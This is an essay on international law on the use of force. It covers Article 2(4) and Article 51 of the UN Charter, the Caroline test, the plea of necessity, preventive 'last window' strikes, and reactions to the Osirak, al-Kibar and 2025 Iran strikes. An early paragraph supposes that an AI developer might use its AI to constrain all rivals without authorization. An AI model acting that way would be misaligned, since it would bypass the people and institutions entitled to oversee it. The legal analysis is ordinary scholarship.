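# Necessity, emergency and "illegal but legitimate" unilateral action in international affairs

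## The rules an emergency action breaks, and the ways to defend breaking them

In international affairs, an action is unilateral if a state, a group of states or a company takes it without authorization from a body that can represent the people affected. The difficult cases arise when a government breaks international law, often by using force in another country, and then says that an emergency left it no choice. The best-known example is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, during the Kosovo conflict. It popularized the phrase "illegal but legitimate", meaning against the law but justified on wider grounds.

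People now ask the question about artificial intelligence because some fear that the first to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could bring disaster on everyone. A government might then say that it had to attack another country's AI project, or a developer might say that it had to use its own AI to constrain all the others, even though no one had given permission.

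### The ban on force and its two exceptions

The basic rule is in the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

The argument that small, quick operations fall outside the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is weak. Defenders say that a raid that destroys one building takes no territory and topples no government, but the article also bans force that is inconsistent with the UN's purposes in any other way. In 1970 the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote, declared that states must not use force to settle disputes or carry out reprisals. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has treated that declaration as evidence of what states accept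 as law. A defender can still reply that averting a catastrophe serves the UN's purposes. That may be right, but under Article 24 the members gave primary responsibility for peace and security to the Security Council, which acts on behalf of them all.

Self-defence is one of the two written exceptions. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" to use force, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must report to the Council immediately. Many of the detailed rules come from outside the text. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), which concerned American support for the contra rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, the International Court of Justice confirmed that defensive force must be necessary and proportionate. The United States said it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours, but the court held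 that an ally may use force only when the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help. It also held that arming rebels is not an armed attack, though sending armed bands across a border can be. The court did not decide whether a state may use force to stop an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the issue.

Security Council authorization, the other exception, is broader. The fifteen-member Council can act on a "threat to the peace" even when no armed attack is imminent, and under Article 42 it can authorize military action if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate. The Council can therefore lawfully authorize preventive force, which is force against a threat that is not yet imminent, but no single government can invoke this exception on its own judgment.

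Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can also block this route, because a decision of this kind needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. Parties to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement action against itself.

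In April 2026, for example, Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, which war between Iran and the United States and Israel had largely closed to shipping. An early draft would have allowed military action to reopen the strait, but three permanent members (Russia, China and France) objected to approving force, according to PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution*. The draft was narrowed to "all defensive means necessary", and later lost any mention of Council authorization. UN News' *Security Council* (2026) recorded eleven votes for the final version and the two vetoes.

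When a veto blocks the Security Council, defenders of unilateral action take it as proof that the Council doesn't work, and argue that it is unfair to ask a state in real peril to wait for it. Critics reply that a veto is a decision, and that the UN Charter's drafters deliberately gave the great powers a right to refuse. I doubt that a veto settles the matter for either side. It shows that a permanent member objected, but we need other evidence to tell whether that member was protecting an ally or had recognized a bad plan.

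The veto can also block Security Council efforts to stop a war already under way. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) lists several draft resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza and some to end the Iran war among those vetoed in recent years. The General Assembly can debate a veto afterwards, as it did on 1 October 2026, but it can only make recommendations on matters of war and peace.

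### Acts short of force

The duty of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another, even without force, over matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice called coercion the essence of unlawful intervention. Arming another country's rebels breaches both this duty and the ban on force.

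The duty to respect sovereignty covers more than coercion. Agents who secretly enter another country to copy files might not coerce anyone, but they still do something there that only the local government may do or permit. Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to computer networks.

In an early case, the International Court of Justice left little room for good reasons as a defence. In 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, damaged two British destroyers, and the British navy went back without Albania's consent to sweep the channel and collect the mines as evidence. Although Britain had a real grievance, the Court refused in 1949 to recognize a right of intervention, "whatever be the present defects in international organization", and added that such a right would in practice belong to the most powerful states. Anyone who argues that the Security Council veto gives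 states a right to act alone still has to answer that passage.

All these duties bind states. A company that acts on its own is subject mainly to national law, but a state that directs a company's act is responsible for it.

### Unwritten law, and the rules it cannot change

The ban on force is also customary law, which arises from the general practice of states when they believe the practice is legally required or permitted. The standard account is the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a set of conclusions drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old, and the conduct of companies does not count towards it. A state's silence may count as accepting the practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances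 called for a reaction.

A state can therefore help to change a customary rule by breaking it. To do so, it must claim a legal right to act as it did, and other states must come to share that claim. If the state appeals to an exception that the rule already contains, it confirms the rule, even when the exception does not fit the facts. The International Court of Justice applied this test in 1986. American officials had explained interventions by citing a country's ideology or level of armaments, but the United States' only legal argument was self-defence. Because it had never claimed that the law allowed intervention on those other grounds, the judges classed the officials' explanations as statements of policy.

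Silence is harder to interpret. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) reports that at the Council's emergency session after the first strikes on Iran in February 2026, only Colombia, apart from Russia and China, clearly framed its statement around the breach of the ban on force. The article warns that such reticence lets single attacks become precedents. That is a fair worry, but a government may keep quiet because it fears Washington or dislikes Tehran, and neither motive is a view about the law.

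Some rules are almost impossible to change in this way. A peremptory norm is a rule of international law from which no exception or agreement can release a state. Under the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a rule becomes peremptory when a very large and representative majority of states accepts it as peremptory. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, a conflicting custom cannot form, and no plea of emergency excuses a breach. Only a later peremptory norm can modify an existing one.

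The International Law Commission's list of examples includes the bans on aggression and genocide. The Commission says states must cooperate to end serious breaches "through lawful means", so the ban on genocide does not itself permit force against a government that commits it.

It is less clear whether every unlawful use of force breaches a peremptory norm. The Commission's list includes aggression, which many lawyers take to mean only the graver uses of force. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, applies the word to unlawful force against another state's sovereignty in general. This difference matters for small strikes, because a strike can be excused only if it does not breach a peremptory norm.

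### Why no court automatically decides

The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have consented, whether for that dispute, through a treaty, or by a general declaration made in advance. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counted seventy-five states with such declarations. Most declarations come with reservations. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, notes that the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration, and that this declaration probably has no real compulsory effect, because Britain requires six months' notice of a claim and can change the declaration's terms in the meantime.

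Yugoslavia sued over the 1999 bombing. Penny recounts that its case against Canada failed because the judges found that Yugoslavia had not been a UN member or a party to the Court's statute at the relevant time. They did not rule on whether the bombing was lawful.

Winning a case may not help much either. Judgments bind the parties, but a state that wants one enforced has to go to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto enforcement. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, it asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The verdict on an emergency claim therefore comes mostly from other governments, scholars and the public, who are often answering different questions.

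### Five ways to defend a breach

Suppose a woman sees smoke coming from under her neighbour's door. The neighbour is away, so she breaks the door down and puts out a fire in the kitchen. The law forbids breaking into people's homes, but she has five possible defences, each of which commits her to something quite different.

Someone who breaks into a house during a fire can say the act was lawful, because the law on break-ins has an exception for fires. In that case she did nothing wrong, and anyone else who sees smoke may do the same. Claims of self-defence and Security Council authorization are of this type, and so is the claim that Kosovo created a new exception.

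Someone who breaks down a door to stop a fire can admit that she broke the law and that no exception covers her, but ask the court to excuse her because she had no other way to stop it. She may still have to pay for the door. States can make a similar plea of necessity under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, if the breach was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Lawyers disagree about whether a successful plea makes the act rightful or only removes responsibility for it.

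A more modest defence is to ask only for reduced blame. Perhaps the fire brigade was two minutes away and she should have waited, but she was frightened and meant well, so the court convicts her and imposes only a token fine. For states, reduced blame usually means mild criticism or a light remedy. In the Corfu Channel case, the judges declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, but they ordered no further remedy.

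Or she can use the "illegal but legitimate" defence. She admits that she broke the law and has no legal excuse, but says that she was morally right and would do it again.

Finally, she can say that the law about doors is meant for ordinary days and did not apply while the street was burning. Political theorists call this a state of exception, in which an authority suspends ordinary law in the name of an emergency. This is the most dangerous of the five defences because a suspended law leaves no standard for judging her conduct. By contrast, an exception for fires would still require a real fire and no more damage than the job needed.

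Governments tend to mix these defences. D'Alessandra sorts the American explanations for the 2026 war into protecting Iranian civilians, changing the regime and self-defence. Self-defence is a recognized legal justification if the facts support it, protecting civilians is a disputed one, and regime change is an aim with no legal defence. A government that calls its act lawful gives its rivals permission to do the same, whereas one that admits a breach leaves the rule intact but has to ask other states to excuse it. In either case, the state that used force bears the burden of justifying it, as D'Alessandra stresses about self-defence.

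### Legality and legitimacy

An action is legal if it conforms with the law in force, and legitimate if it is justified, or accepted as justified, on wider grounds. Much of the writing on the subject confuses the two.

Suppose the woman saw no smoke and wanted to look through her neighbour's letters, but told everyone there was a fire. The whole street may applaud her, and her act would then be accepted as justified even though it wasn't. In the opposite case, there is a fire and she saves the building, but the neighbours, who never liked her, refuse to believe it. Votes and public statements are evidence that an act was accepted as justified. Showing that it was justified requires facts about the danger and the alternatives, and an argument about what those facts permit.

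A government may also accept an attack without believing that states have a legal right to carry out such attacks. It may think the attack was right, or simply be glad that somebody else did it. Acceptance helps to create customary law only when it reflects a belief in a legal right.

### The order of the questions

Anyone assessing a claim of emergency does best to start with the law, because starting with morality makes it tempting to bend the law to fit the moral conclusion. At every step they also have to ask whether the emergency was real and whether the stated aim was the true one, since any of the five defences can be used as a pretext.

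1. Who did what to whom, and did the act breach the ban on force, the duty of non-intervention or the duty to respect sovereignty?
2. Did the state concerned consent, or did the Security Council authorize the act?
3. If not, was it self-defence against an armed attack, or against one that was about to happen?
4. If not, has customary law come to permit acts of this kind, with states both claiming and accepting a legal right?
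5. If the act was a breach, does the plea of necessity excuse it, or does a peremptory norm rule the plea out?
6. If nothing excuses it, do the circumstances reduce the blame?
7. If the actor says that the law did not apply, who decided that there was an emergency, and who can declare it over?
8. Was the act right all the same, by criteria that the judge would also apply to a rival, and, as a separate matter, who has accepted it as right?

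## Testing a claim of self-defence against a future threat

Governments that strike first usually say they acted in self-defence, since it is the one exception to the ban on force that a state can invoke without anyone's permission. But Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack, and the attack they fear hasn't happened yet. To judge how imminent an attack must be, lawyers usually start with the Caroline incident on the Niagara River in 1837.

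### The *Caroline*

That winter, American sympathizers used a steamer, the *Caroline*, to bring arms and supplies to rebels against Canada's colonial government who were camped by the river. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia acting under British authority crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and let the current take it over Niagara Falls. Probably one American died. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, describes how close Britain and the United States then came to war, especially when New York put a British subject on trial for murder.

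Kearley notes in *Raising the Caroline* that Britain pleaded both self-preservation and self-defence. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The raiders' conduct also had to be "limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". Britain's envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this test the following year but maintained that the raid had met it, and the two governments never resolved their disagreement over the facts.

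The burning of the *Caroline* is the wrong example to cite for a lawful first strike, because Britain was answering an attack already under way. Waxman points out that weeks earlier the rebels had crossed from New York, occupied a piece of Canadian territory and started shelling the mainland from it. Waxman also admits to having described the case wrongly in the past. The Nuremberg tribunal still quoted Webster's formula in 1946 when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. Green, in *Docking the Caroline*, reports that a number of scholars now question the formula's relevance. Its poor fit with the facts of the raid doesn't settle that question, because states can turn a phrase into customary law by relying on it later.

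### Force only after an attack

Two phrases in Article 51 support opposing readings. Strict readers rely on "if an armed attack occurs" and argue that the drafters would not have written a condition that was to have no effect. Their opponents rely on "inherent right", which they say preserves the customary right that existed before 1945, including Webster's formula.

The best argument for the strict reading is that outsiders can check whether an attack has happened, but not whether one will. The state claiming self-defence has to prove only that the attack happened and who launched it. The British scholar Ian Brownlie read the article this way, and in 2005 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing states, opposed any reinterpretation of the article.

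One objection is that a navy shouldn't have to wait for an enemy fleet to arrive. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli international lawyer, answered it with what he called interceptive self-defence, in which an attack begins when the attacker commits itself in an apparently irrevocable way. The United States could therefore have lawfully sunk the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor. The defender needs evidence of the commitment, which is harder to get than evidence of an explosion but still concerns something the adversary has done.

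### Force against an imminent attack

The United States and the United Kingdom, among others, hold that a state may also act when an attack is about to happen. A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General took the same view in 2004, provided that no other means would deflect the attack and the response was proportionate. The argument is that a right to respond only after the first attack is worthless if that attack could destroy the state's ability to respond. A state making this claim has to show that its adversary has the means to attack, has decided to do so and is making preparations that leave little time.

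The difficulty is deciding how little time must remain before an attack counts as imminent. The George W. Bush administration's National Security Strategy of 2002 argued that lawyers had tied imminence to visible preparations, such as armies massing at a border, which terrorists and what it called rogue states would not make. It proposed acting even if "uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The document called this pre-emption, but much of what it described was preventive force. It also warned other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq six months later.

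Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, tried to give the idea more discipline in 2012. The sixteen Bethlehem principles deal with self-defence against armed groups, and they make imminence depend on several factors together:

- how immediate the threat is, and of what kind
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
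- how much harm it would do
- whether there will be a later chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders

The Obama administration used almost the same list in a 2016 report, which Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* quotes in defence of the 2026 strikes. Applying the list to states rather than armed groups needs more argument than it usually gets. A group that bombs a city every few months has established a pattern of attacks, and the only open question is when it will strike next. The case against a state that has never attacked has to rest on the other factors. Bethlehem assigned these no weights, so a government can let the size of the feared harm make up for a low probability of attack.

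### Force when the last window is closing

Some lawyers think that the calendar is the wrong thing to look at. The last moment at which defence can work may come long before the attack, and a state that waits past it has lost. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), by the retired US Army lawyer Thomas Oakley, gives the fullest recent defence of this view. Oakley sets three conditions, each with its own evidence:

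1. The adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack, or something equivalent. A record of attacks through proxies can show this.
2. Alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable. Repeated broken agreements can show this.
3. Competent intelligence indicates that force is needed now, either because an attack is in preparation or because the chance to prevent a far worse future is about to disappear.

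Oakley also asks the government to explain itself in public on all three, which is more than most governments do.

Two different arguments go by the name "last window". The narrow one appears in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of cyber operations by an international group of experts. A majority asked whether failing to act now would leave the state unable to defend itself when the attack came. But the manual requires an attacker who is clearly committed to attacking, and it rejects strikes on one who lacks either the means or the intent. The wide version, which Oakley also accepts, needs no planned attack, only a hostile state that is acquiring dangerous weapons and will soon be too well protected to stop. Oakley borrows Dinstein's idea of commitment, treating the weapons programme as a step towards the attack. That stretches the idea a long way, because a weapons programme is not irrevocable: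 South Africa built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. A strike that a general staff has planned for months is also difficult to reconcile with Webster's phrase "no moment for deliberation", although Waxman thinks Webster's formula can be read flexibly.

The 2004 panel rejected the wide version, writing of unilateral preventive action that "[a]llowing one to so act is to allow all." It said that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused to authorise the action, there would be time for other strategies.

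A government can avoid the dispute over imminence by arguing that the attack started long ago. Under the "accumulation of events" doctrine, a series of small incidents can add up to an armed attack, and Duke University's post argues that a state already in a conflict need not show imminence again before each strike. This argument is sound when the fighting is continuous but doubtful after a ceasefire. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) makes that objection to Israel's version of the claim. A government that counts back through decades of hostility could always claim that an earlier war was still going on.

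### One threat, three answers

Suppose Arvia and Belmark are neighbours, and Belmark's leaders often say Arvia should not exist. In May, Arvia learns that Belmark is building missiles and will move them in June into tunnels no bomb can reach. In September, Arvia intercepts an order to attack on 1 October, and Belmark launches the attack that day.

On the strict reading, Arvia may use force on 1 October, or slightly earlier if it can show that Belmark could no longer turn back. Someone who accepts self-defence against an imminent attack would allow a strike in the last days of September if nothing else would stop the launch. But by then the missiles will be under a mountain, and the strike will probably fail.

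The wide last-window argument allows Arvia to strike in May, when a strike would work, even though Belmark has not yet ordered an attack. Belmark may want the missiles only to deter Arvia, or its government may fall in July, and after a strike nobody could find out whether Belmark would have attacked. The narrow version allows a strike in May only if Arvia already has proof that Belmark has decided to attack. The two versions therefore disagree over whether a state may act against an adversary's future capability before it knows whether the adversary has decided to use it.

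### Necessity and proportionality

A state with a right to defend itself must still meet the two conditions from the Nicaragua case, necessity and proportionality. Necessity here means that no peaceful alternative would be enough. This is separate from the plea of necessity. The International Court of Justice (1996) added in its opinion on nuclear weapons that both conditions apply whatever weapon the state uses.

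In practice, the limits on self-defence constrain states only loosely once an attack has happened. *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law* (Dill, 2023) cites research that found an "almost irrebuttable presumption" that a victim's resort to force is necessary. In the *Oil Platforms* case, about American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", but it never determined whether the United States had peaceful alternatives. It observed that the United States had not complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that the United States had not seen the attacks on them as necessary.

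This leniency makes sense for a state under attack. A state that strikes first has had time to choose, so it should have to show why sanctions, inspections, deterrence or better defences would not have been enough. The broken agreements that Oakley emphasizes prove only that one of these alternatives has failed.

Proportionality is even harder to judge. Some lawyers compare defensive force with the attack that provoked it, and others compare it with the aim it serves. Before an attack, only the second comparison is possible, and if the aim is to save the country, almost any amount of force looks proportionate. A careful judge would weigh the strike's expected benefit against the deaths it would cause and the risk of a wider war. If bombing would delay Belmark's missiles by a year, the benefit is a year's delay, adjusted for the chance that Belmark would have used them. The laws of war add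 limits that no aim can override, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

### Self-preservation and the 1996 opinion

A government that fears for its country's existence may say that none of these conditions should bind it. Natural-law writers such as the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held that a state's first duty was to survive, and governments derived a right of self-preservation from this. According to Just Security, states used this right to justify preventive strikes, interventions in neighbouring countries and the suppression of unrest that might spread. Forcese, in *Banning War*, traces how Webster's formula began as one example of this broad right and ended as the model of self-defence, no longer part of any broader right. Whether a government called its force defensive mattered little while war itself was legal, but it came to matter more as states moved to outlaw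 war in the twentieth century.

Most lawyers think the Charter ended whatever was left of the old right. Just Security suggests that it may have survived, citing the word "inherent" in Article 51, American practice after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Israel's actions against Iran. This evidence is weak because "inherent" describes self-defence, and the United States and Israel also justified their actions as self-defence, which confirms the existing rule under the Nicaragua test.

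The 1996 opinion is better evidence, though it supports less than people often claim. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered that such acts would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not "conclude definitively" whether they would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it.

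The judges also disagreed about what the Court's conclusion meant, according to the United Nations' summary of the opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Judge Guillaume reasoned that states remain free to act where the law is silent. Bedjaoui insisted that the Court had only recorded an uncertainty, and thought it rash to rank a state's survival above humanity's. Judge Fleischhauer saw a very narrow option for a state to use nuclear weapons against an attack that threatened its existence, if it met every condition of self-defence. Vice-President Schwebel dissented, appalled that after months of work the Court had found no law on the most serious question of the age.

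None of this helps a state that wants to strike first, because the uncertainty concerned the weapons a state may use while defending itself. The same judges unanimously held that nuclear force which breaches Article 2(4) and fails the requirements of Article 51 is unlawful, so a state must have a right of self-defence before the question of its survival arises.

### Can the law demand a state's suicide?

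Dill quotes a judge who wrote in 1996 that international law is not entitled to demand "the self-abandonment, the suicide" of a state. The argument is strong. People accept law partly because it protects them, and a government that let its population die to keep a treaty would have failed them. The threat of a later penalty also could not deter a government from breaking a treaty to prevent those deaths. According to Just Security, Israel's position is that the Security Council did nothing about Iran, while lawyers told Israel to wait until a mortal attack had come or was imminent.

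As Dill points out, domestic law sometimes forbids individuals to do what they must to survive. Nobody may kill fifty bystanders, even if there is no other way to stay alive. Governments do suspend ordinary law when the whole country is in danger, because its legal system would perish with it, but international law would survive the loss of one state. Dill finds that international law nevertheless leaves a victim state great freedom to decide its war aims, the scale of its response and when to stop. Dill objects only to the freedom over scale, because it could let a war grow until it endangers everyone. A state has any of this freedom only once an armed attack has occurred, and the Court does not defer to the state's own claim that one has.

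The more serious reply is that each state would judge its own peril, and one state's fear can give its rival the same reason to strike first. If Arvia may strike in May because Belmark will soon be out of reach, Belmark can foresee this and claim the right to strike in April. Both governments could be sincere. At Nuremberg the defence argued that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to act in Norway. The tribunal answered that such a claim "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if international law was ever to be enforced. A government in danger has to make the first judgement itself, but others may still find that it judged wrongly.

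The argument that international law is not a suicide pact is most persuasive when a weapon could destroy a country without warning, because a state required to wait until an attack was imminent might have no time to defend itself. Even then, the argument supports a strike only on an adversary that has decided to attack. A state that merely fears such a decision has to accept the risk, as most rivals of nuclear powers have done since 1945.

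## Reading the world's reaction to strikes on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran

Israel has repeatedly refused to accept that risk. It bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States joined in days later. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

Other governments reacted very differently each time. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid on Iraq, hardly anyone protested about Syria, and in 2026 several Western governments backed an attack that most international lawyers thought illegal. One could read these reactions as a sign that states are slowly coming to accept a right to bomb a hostile country's nuclear programme.

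Whether there is such a trend depends on whether these governments believed the law allowed the strikes or were merely glad of the result. A silent government may hold either view, or may not have thought about it much.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was helping Iraq to build near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel acknowledged it immediately and defended it in a letter to the Security Council, which *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) quotes at length. Israel said that Iraq had designed the reactor to produce Hiroshima-sized bombs and that Israel would be the target. It said it had to act before Iraq switched the reactor on, because bombing it later would spread radioactive fallout over people living nearby. In the Council's debates, Israel's representative expressly relied on Article 51.

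The letter also announced that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against it, a policy later called the Begin Doctrine after the prime minister, Menachem Begin. This is the wide version of the last-window argument, since Israel offered no evidence that Iraq had decided to attack.

The UN Security Council rejected the argument by fifteen votes to none. *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned Israel's raid on Osirak as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress". Much of the resolution concerns safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had testified that its safeguards there were working. Israel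 had never joined, and the Council called on it to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. The Council imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister blamed on American protection of Israel.

The United States voted for the condemnation and delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The British ambassador saw no "instant or overwhelming necessity", a phrase that closely follows the wording of Webster's test. Neither denied that a state may forestall an imminent attack. The vote is therefore strong evidence that states rejected Israel's claim about Osirak, but it gives little support to the strict reading of Article 51, because governments could vote for it whether or not they thought force against an imminent attack was lawful.

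The General Assembly went further that November, calling the raid an act of aggression and asking all states to stop arming Israel. The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Iraq (nuclear installations) (1981)* (2024) gives the vote as 109 to 2, with 34 abstentions. Israel and the United States voted against.

Those abstentions are easy to misread. JTA's *UN Assembly Condemns Israel* reports that every member of the European Economic Community except Greece abstained. Yet the UN Security Council's roll call shows that France, Ireland and the United Kingdom had all voted to condemn the raid in June, five months earlier. The arms embargo is a likelier reason for their abstention than a new belief that the raid was lawful. The same caution applies to the UN General Assembly's *Armed Israeli aggression against the Iraqi nuclear installations* (1986), which passed with only 86 votes in favour, 5 against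 and 55 abstentions. Some governments may have changed their minds about preventive strikes by then, and others may have been tired of voting on the subject every year.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush declined, according to *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS. The Bush administration was nevertheless "very happy" to see the threat gone, said James Jeffrey, a former adviser quoted in Common Dreams' *Israel's Admission of 2007 Clandestine Bombing of Syria Contains This Warning* (2018).

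Both Israel and Syria then tried to hide what had happened. Weitz (2007), in *Israeli Airstrike in Syria*, describes unusually severe censorship in Israel, where the air force admitted in October only that it had hit a military target "deep inside Syria". Syria consistently denied building a reactor, but its account of the strike kept changing. Officials first said that Syrian air defences had driven the planes away, then that the bombs had fallen on empty desert or an empty warehouse. The vice-president said that Israel had hit an Arab League agricultural facility, and President Bashar al-Assad eventually described the target as an abandoned army base.

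The Security Council never debated the strike on al-Kibar. North Korea was one of the few governments to protest, and it had an obvious interest because it had helped build the reactor.

In April 2008 the United States published its intelligence on al-Kibar, including photographs from inside the building. The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticized Washington for withholding the information and Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could see it. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. Israel confirmed the target only in March 2018, and still gave no legal justification. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said then that Israel's policy of stopping its enemies from getting nuclear weapons had not changed, according to the Arms Control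 Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*.

### Why al-Kibar drew so little protest

Secrecy is a good explanation for why governments said little about the raid in the first few months, since they could not sensibly judge it without being told what the target was. But it doesn't explain why they said no more after the target was disclosed in April 2008.

Another possibility is that states were silent in 2007 because Israel had given them no legal claim to answer, as it had in its 1981 letter. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes this argument in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018). The Non-Aligned Movement had rejected pre-emptive self-defence only two years before the strike, and Heller doubts that its members would have let such a claim pass if Israel had made it openly. The movement's 2012 summit offers some support for this,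 as it condemned the strike as a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter. But the condemnation came almost five years after the strike, at a summit hosted by Iran, Syria's closest ally.

Syria's own behaviour probably mattered more than either. Iraq sent the Council a telegram the day after the Osirak raid, whereas Syria complained about its airspace but insisted that Israel had hit nothing important. Any government taking up Syria's case would have had to describe an injury that Syria denied. Chachko reports that Israel wanted a small, unacknowledged strike so that Assad could deny having a nuclear programme and would feel less pressure to retaliate. If Israel arranged the silence in advance, we can infer little from it about what anyone thought of the law. Syria also had few supporters, because its interference in Lebanon and its ties to Iran had alienated most Arab governments.

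Iraq had declared Osirak and let inspectors in, whereas Syria had built al-Kibar in secret. That secrecy surely lost Syria sympathy, but it does not make the bombing any more lawful, because a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives other states no right to use force. The IAEA's board should report such a breach to the Security Council, as it eventually did with Syria.

Finally, governments may have come to fear the spread of nuclear weapons more than preventive strikes. Inspectors had uncovered a large secret programme in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea had tested a bomb in 2006. Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike* reported that Daryl Kimball, then director of the Arms Control Association, an American group, took the silence as tacit approval. That is plausible, although the 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that turned out not to exist,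 had made many governments more suspicious of claims about secret weapons programmes.

If governments changed their minds about proliferation and also came to believe that the law allowed such strikes, that could support a new legal right. But comparing Osirak with al-Kibar can't isolate a change of mind about proliferation, because the two cases differ in all these respects.

### When silence counts as acceptance

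The International Law Commission's test for silence applies only to a failure to react "over time". It requires that the state was in a position to react and that the circumstances called for a reaction. A state is in a position to react only if it knows about the practice, or if the practice is so public that it must have known. According to the Commission's commentary, a reaction is usually called for when the practice harms the silent state's interests, directly or indirectly.

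Most governments were not in a position to react to al-Kibar until April 2008, but they then had ten years to do so, which is long enough. The remaining question is whether the circumstances called for a reaction, and Heller and Chachko disagree about this. Heller says they did not, because a state that gives no legal justification leaves others to guess at its view of the law, and they have no duty to denounce a view they can only guess at. Chachko, replying below Heller's post, points out that the Commission never required the acting state to state a legal position. Either the strike itself or the admission in 2018 might have called for a reaction.

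Chachko has the better reading of the text. But even if governments did accept something by staying silent, they did not accept a definite rule, because Israel never said whether the right was to bomb any reactor that might produce a weapon, only an undeclared one, or only one that belongs to a neighbour with whom the attacker is still formally at war. Heller adds that if Israel knew the strike was illegal and went ahead anyway, its conduct might even count as evidence for the existing rule. The interviews that Israeli leaders gave in 2018 show no sign that they thought the strike was illegal, and suggest that they kept quiet mainly to avoid a war with Syria.

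Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) conclude in *Quantum of Silence* that no amount of silence has "clear doctrinal force" in the law on using force. Most of what states do and say in this field gets no public response, and if silence is the normal reaction, it can't show which practices governments accept.

The attacks on Iran are a better test, because the attackers admitted them and defended them in legal terms, and Iran protested loudly.

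### Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israeli cities. The United States then bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Mekay (2025), in *Airstrikes on Iran*, reports at least 224 deaths in Iran, most of them civilians, and 24 in Israel.

The two governments said that Iran was in the last stages of assembling a nuclear device and that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop it. Israel disclosed little of its intelligence, and American assessments from that March conflicted with the claim. Some scholars made a different argument for Israel, that the war was already under way because Iran had been attacking it since October 2023 through armed groups such as Hezbollah and had twice fired missiles at it directly.

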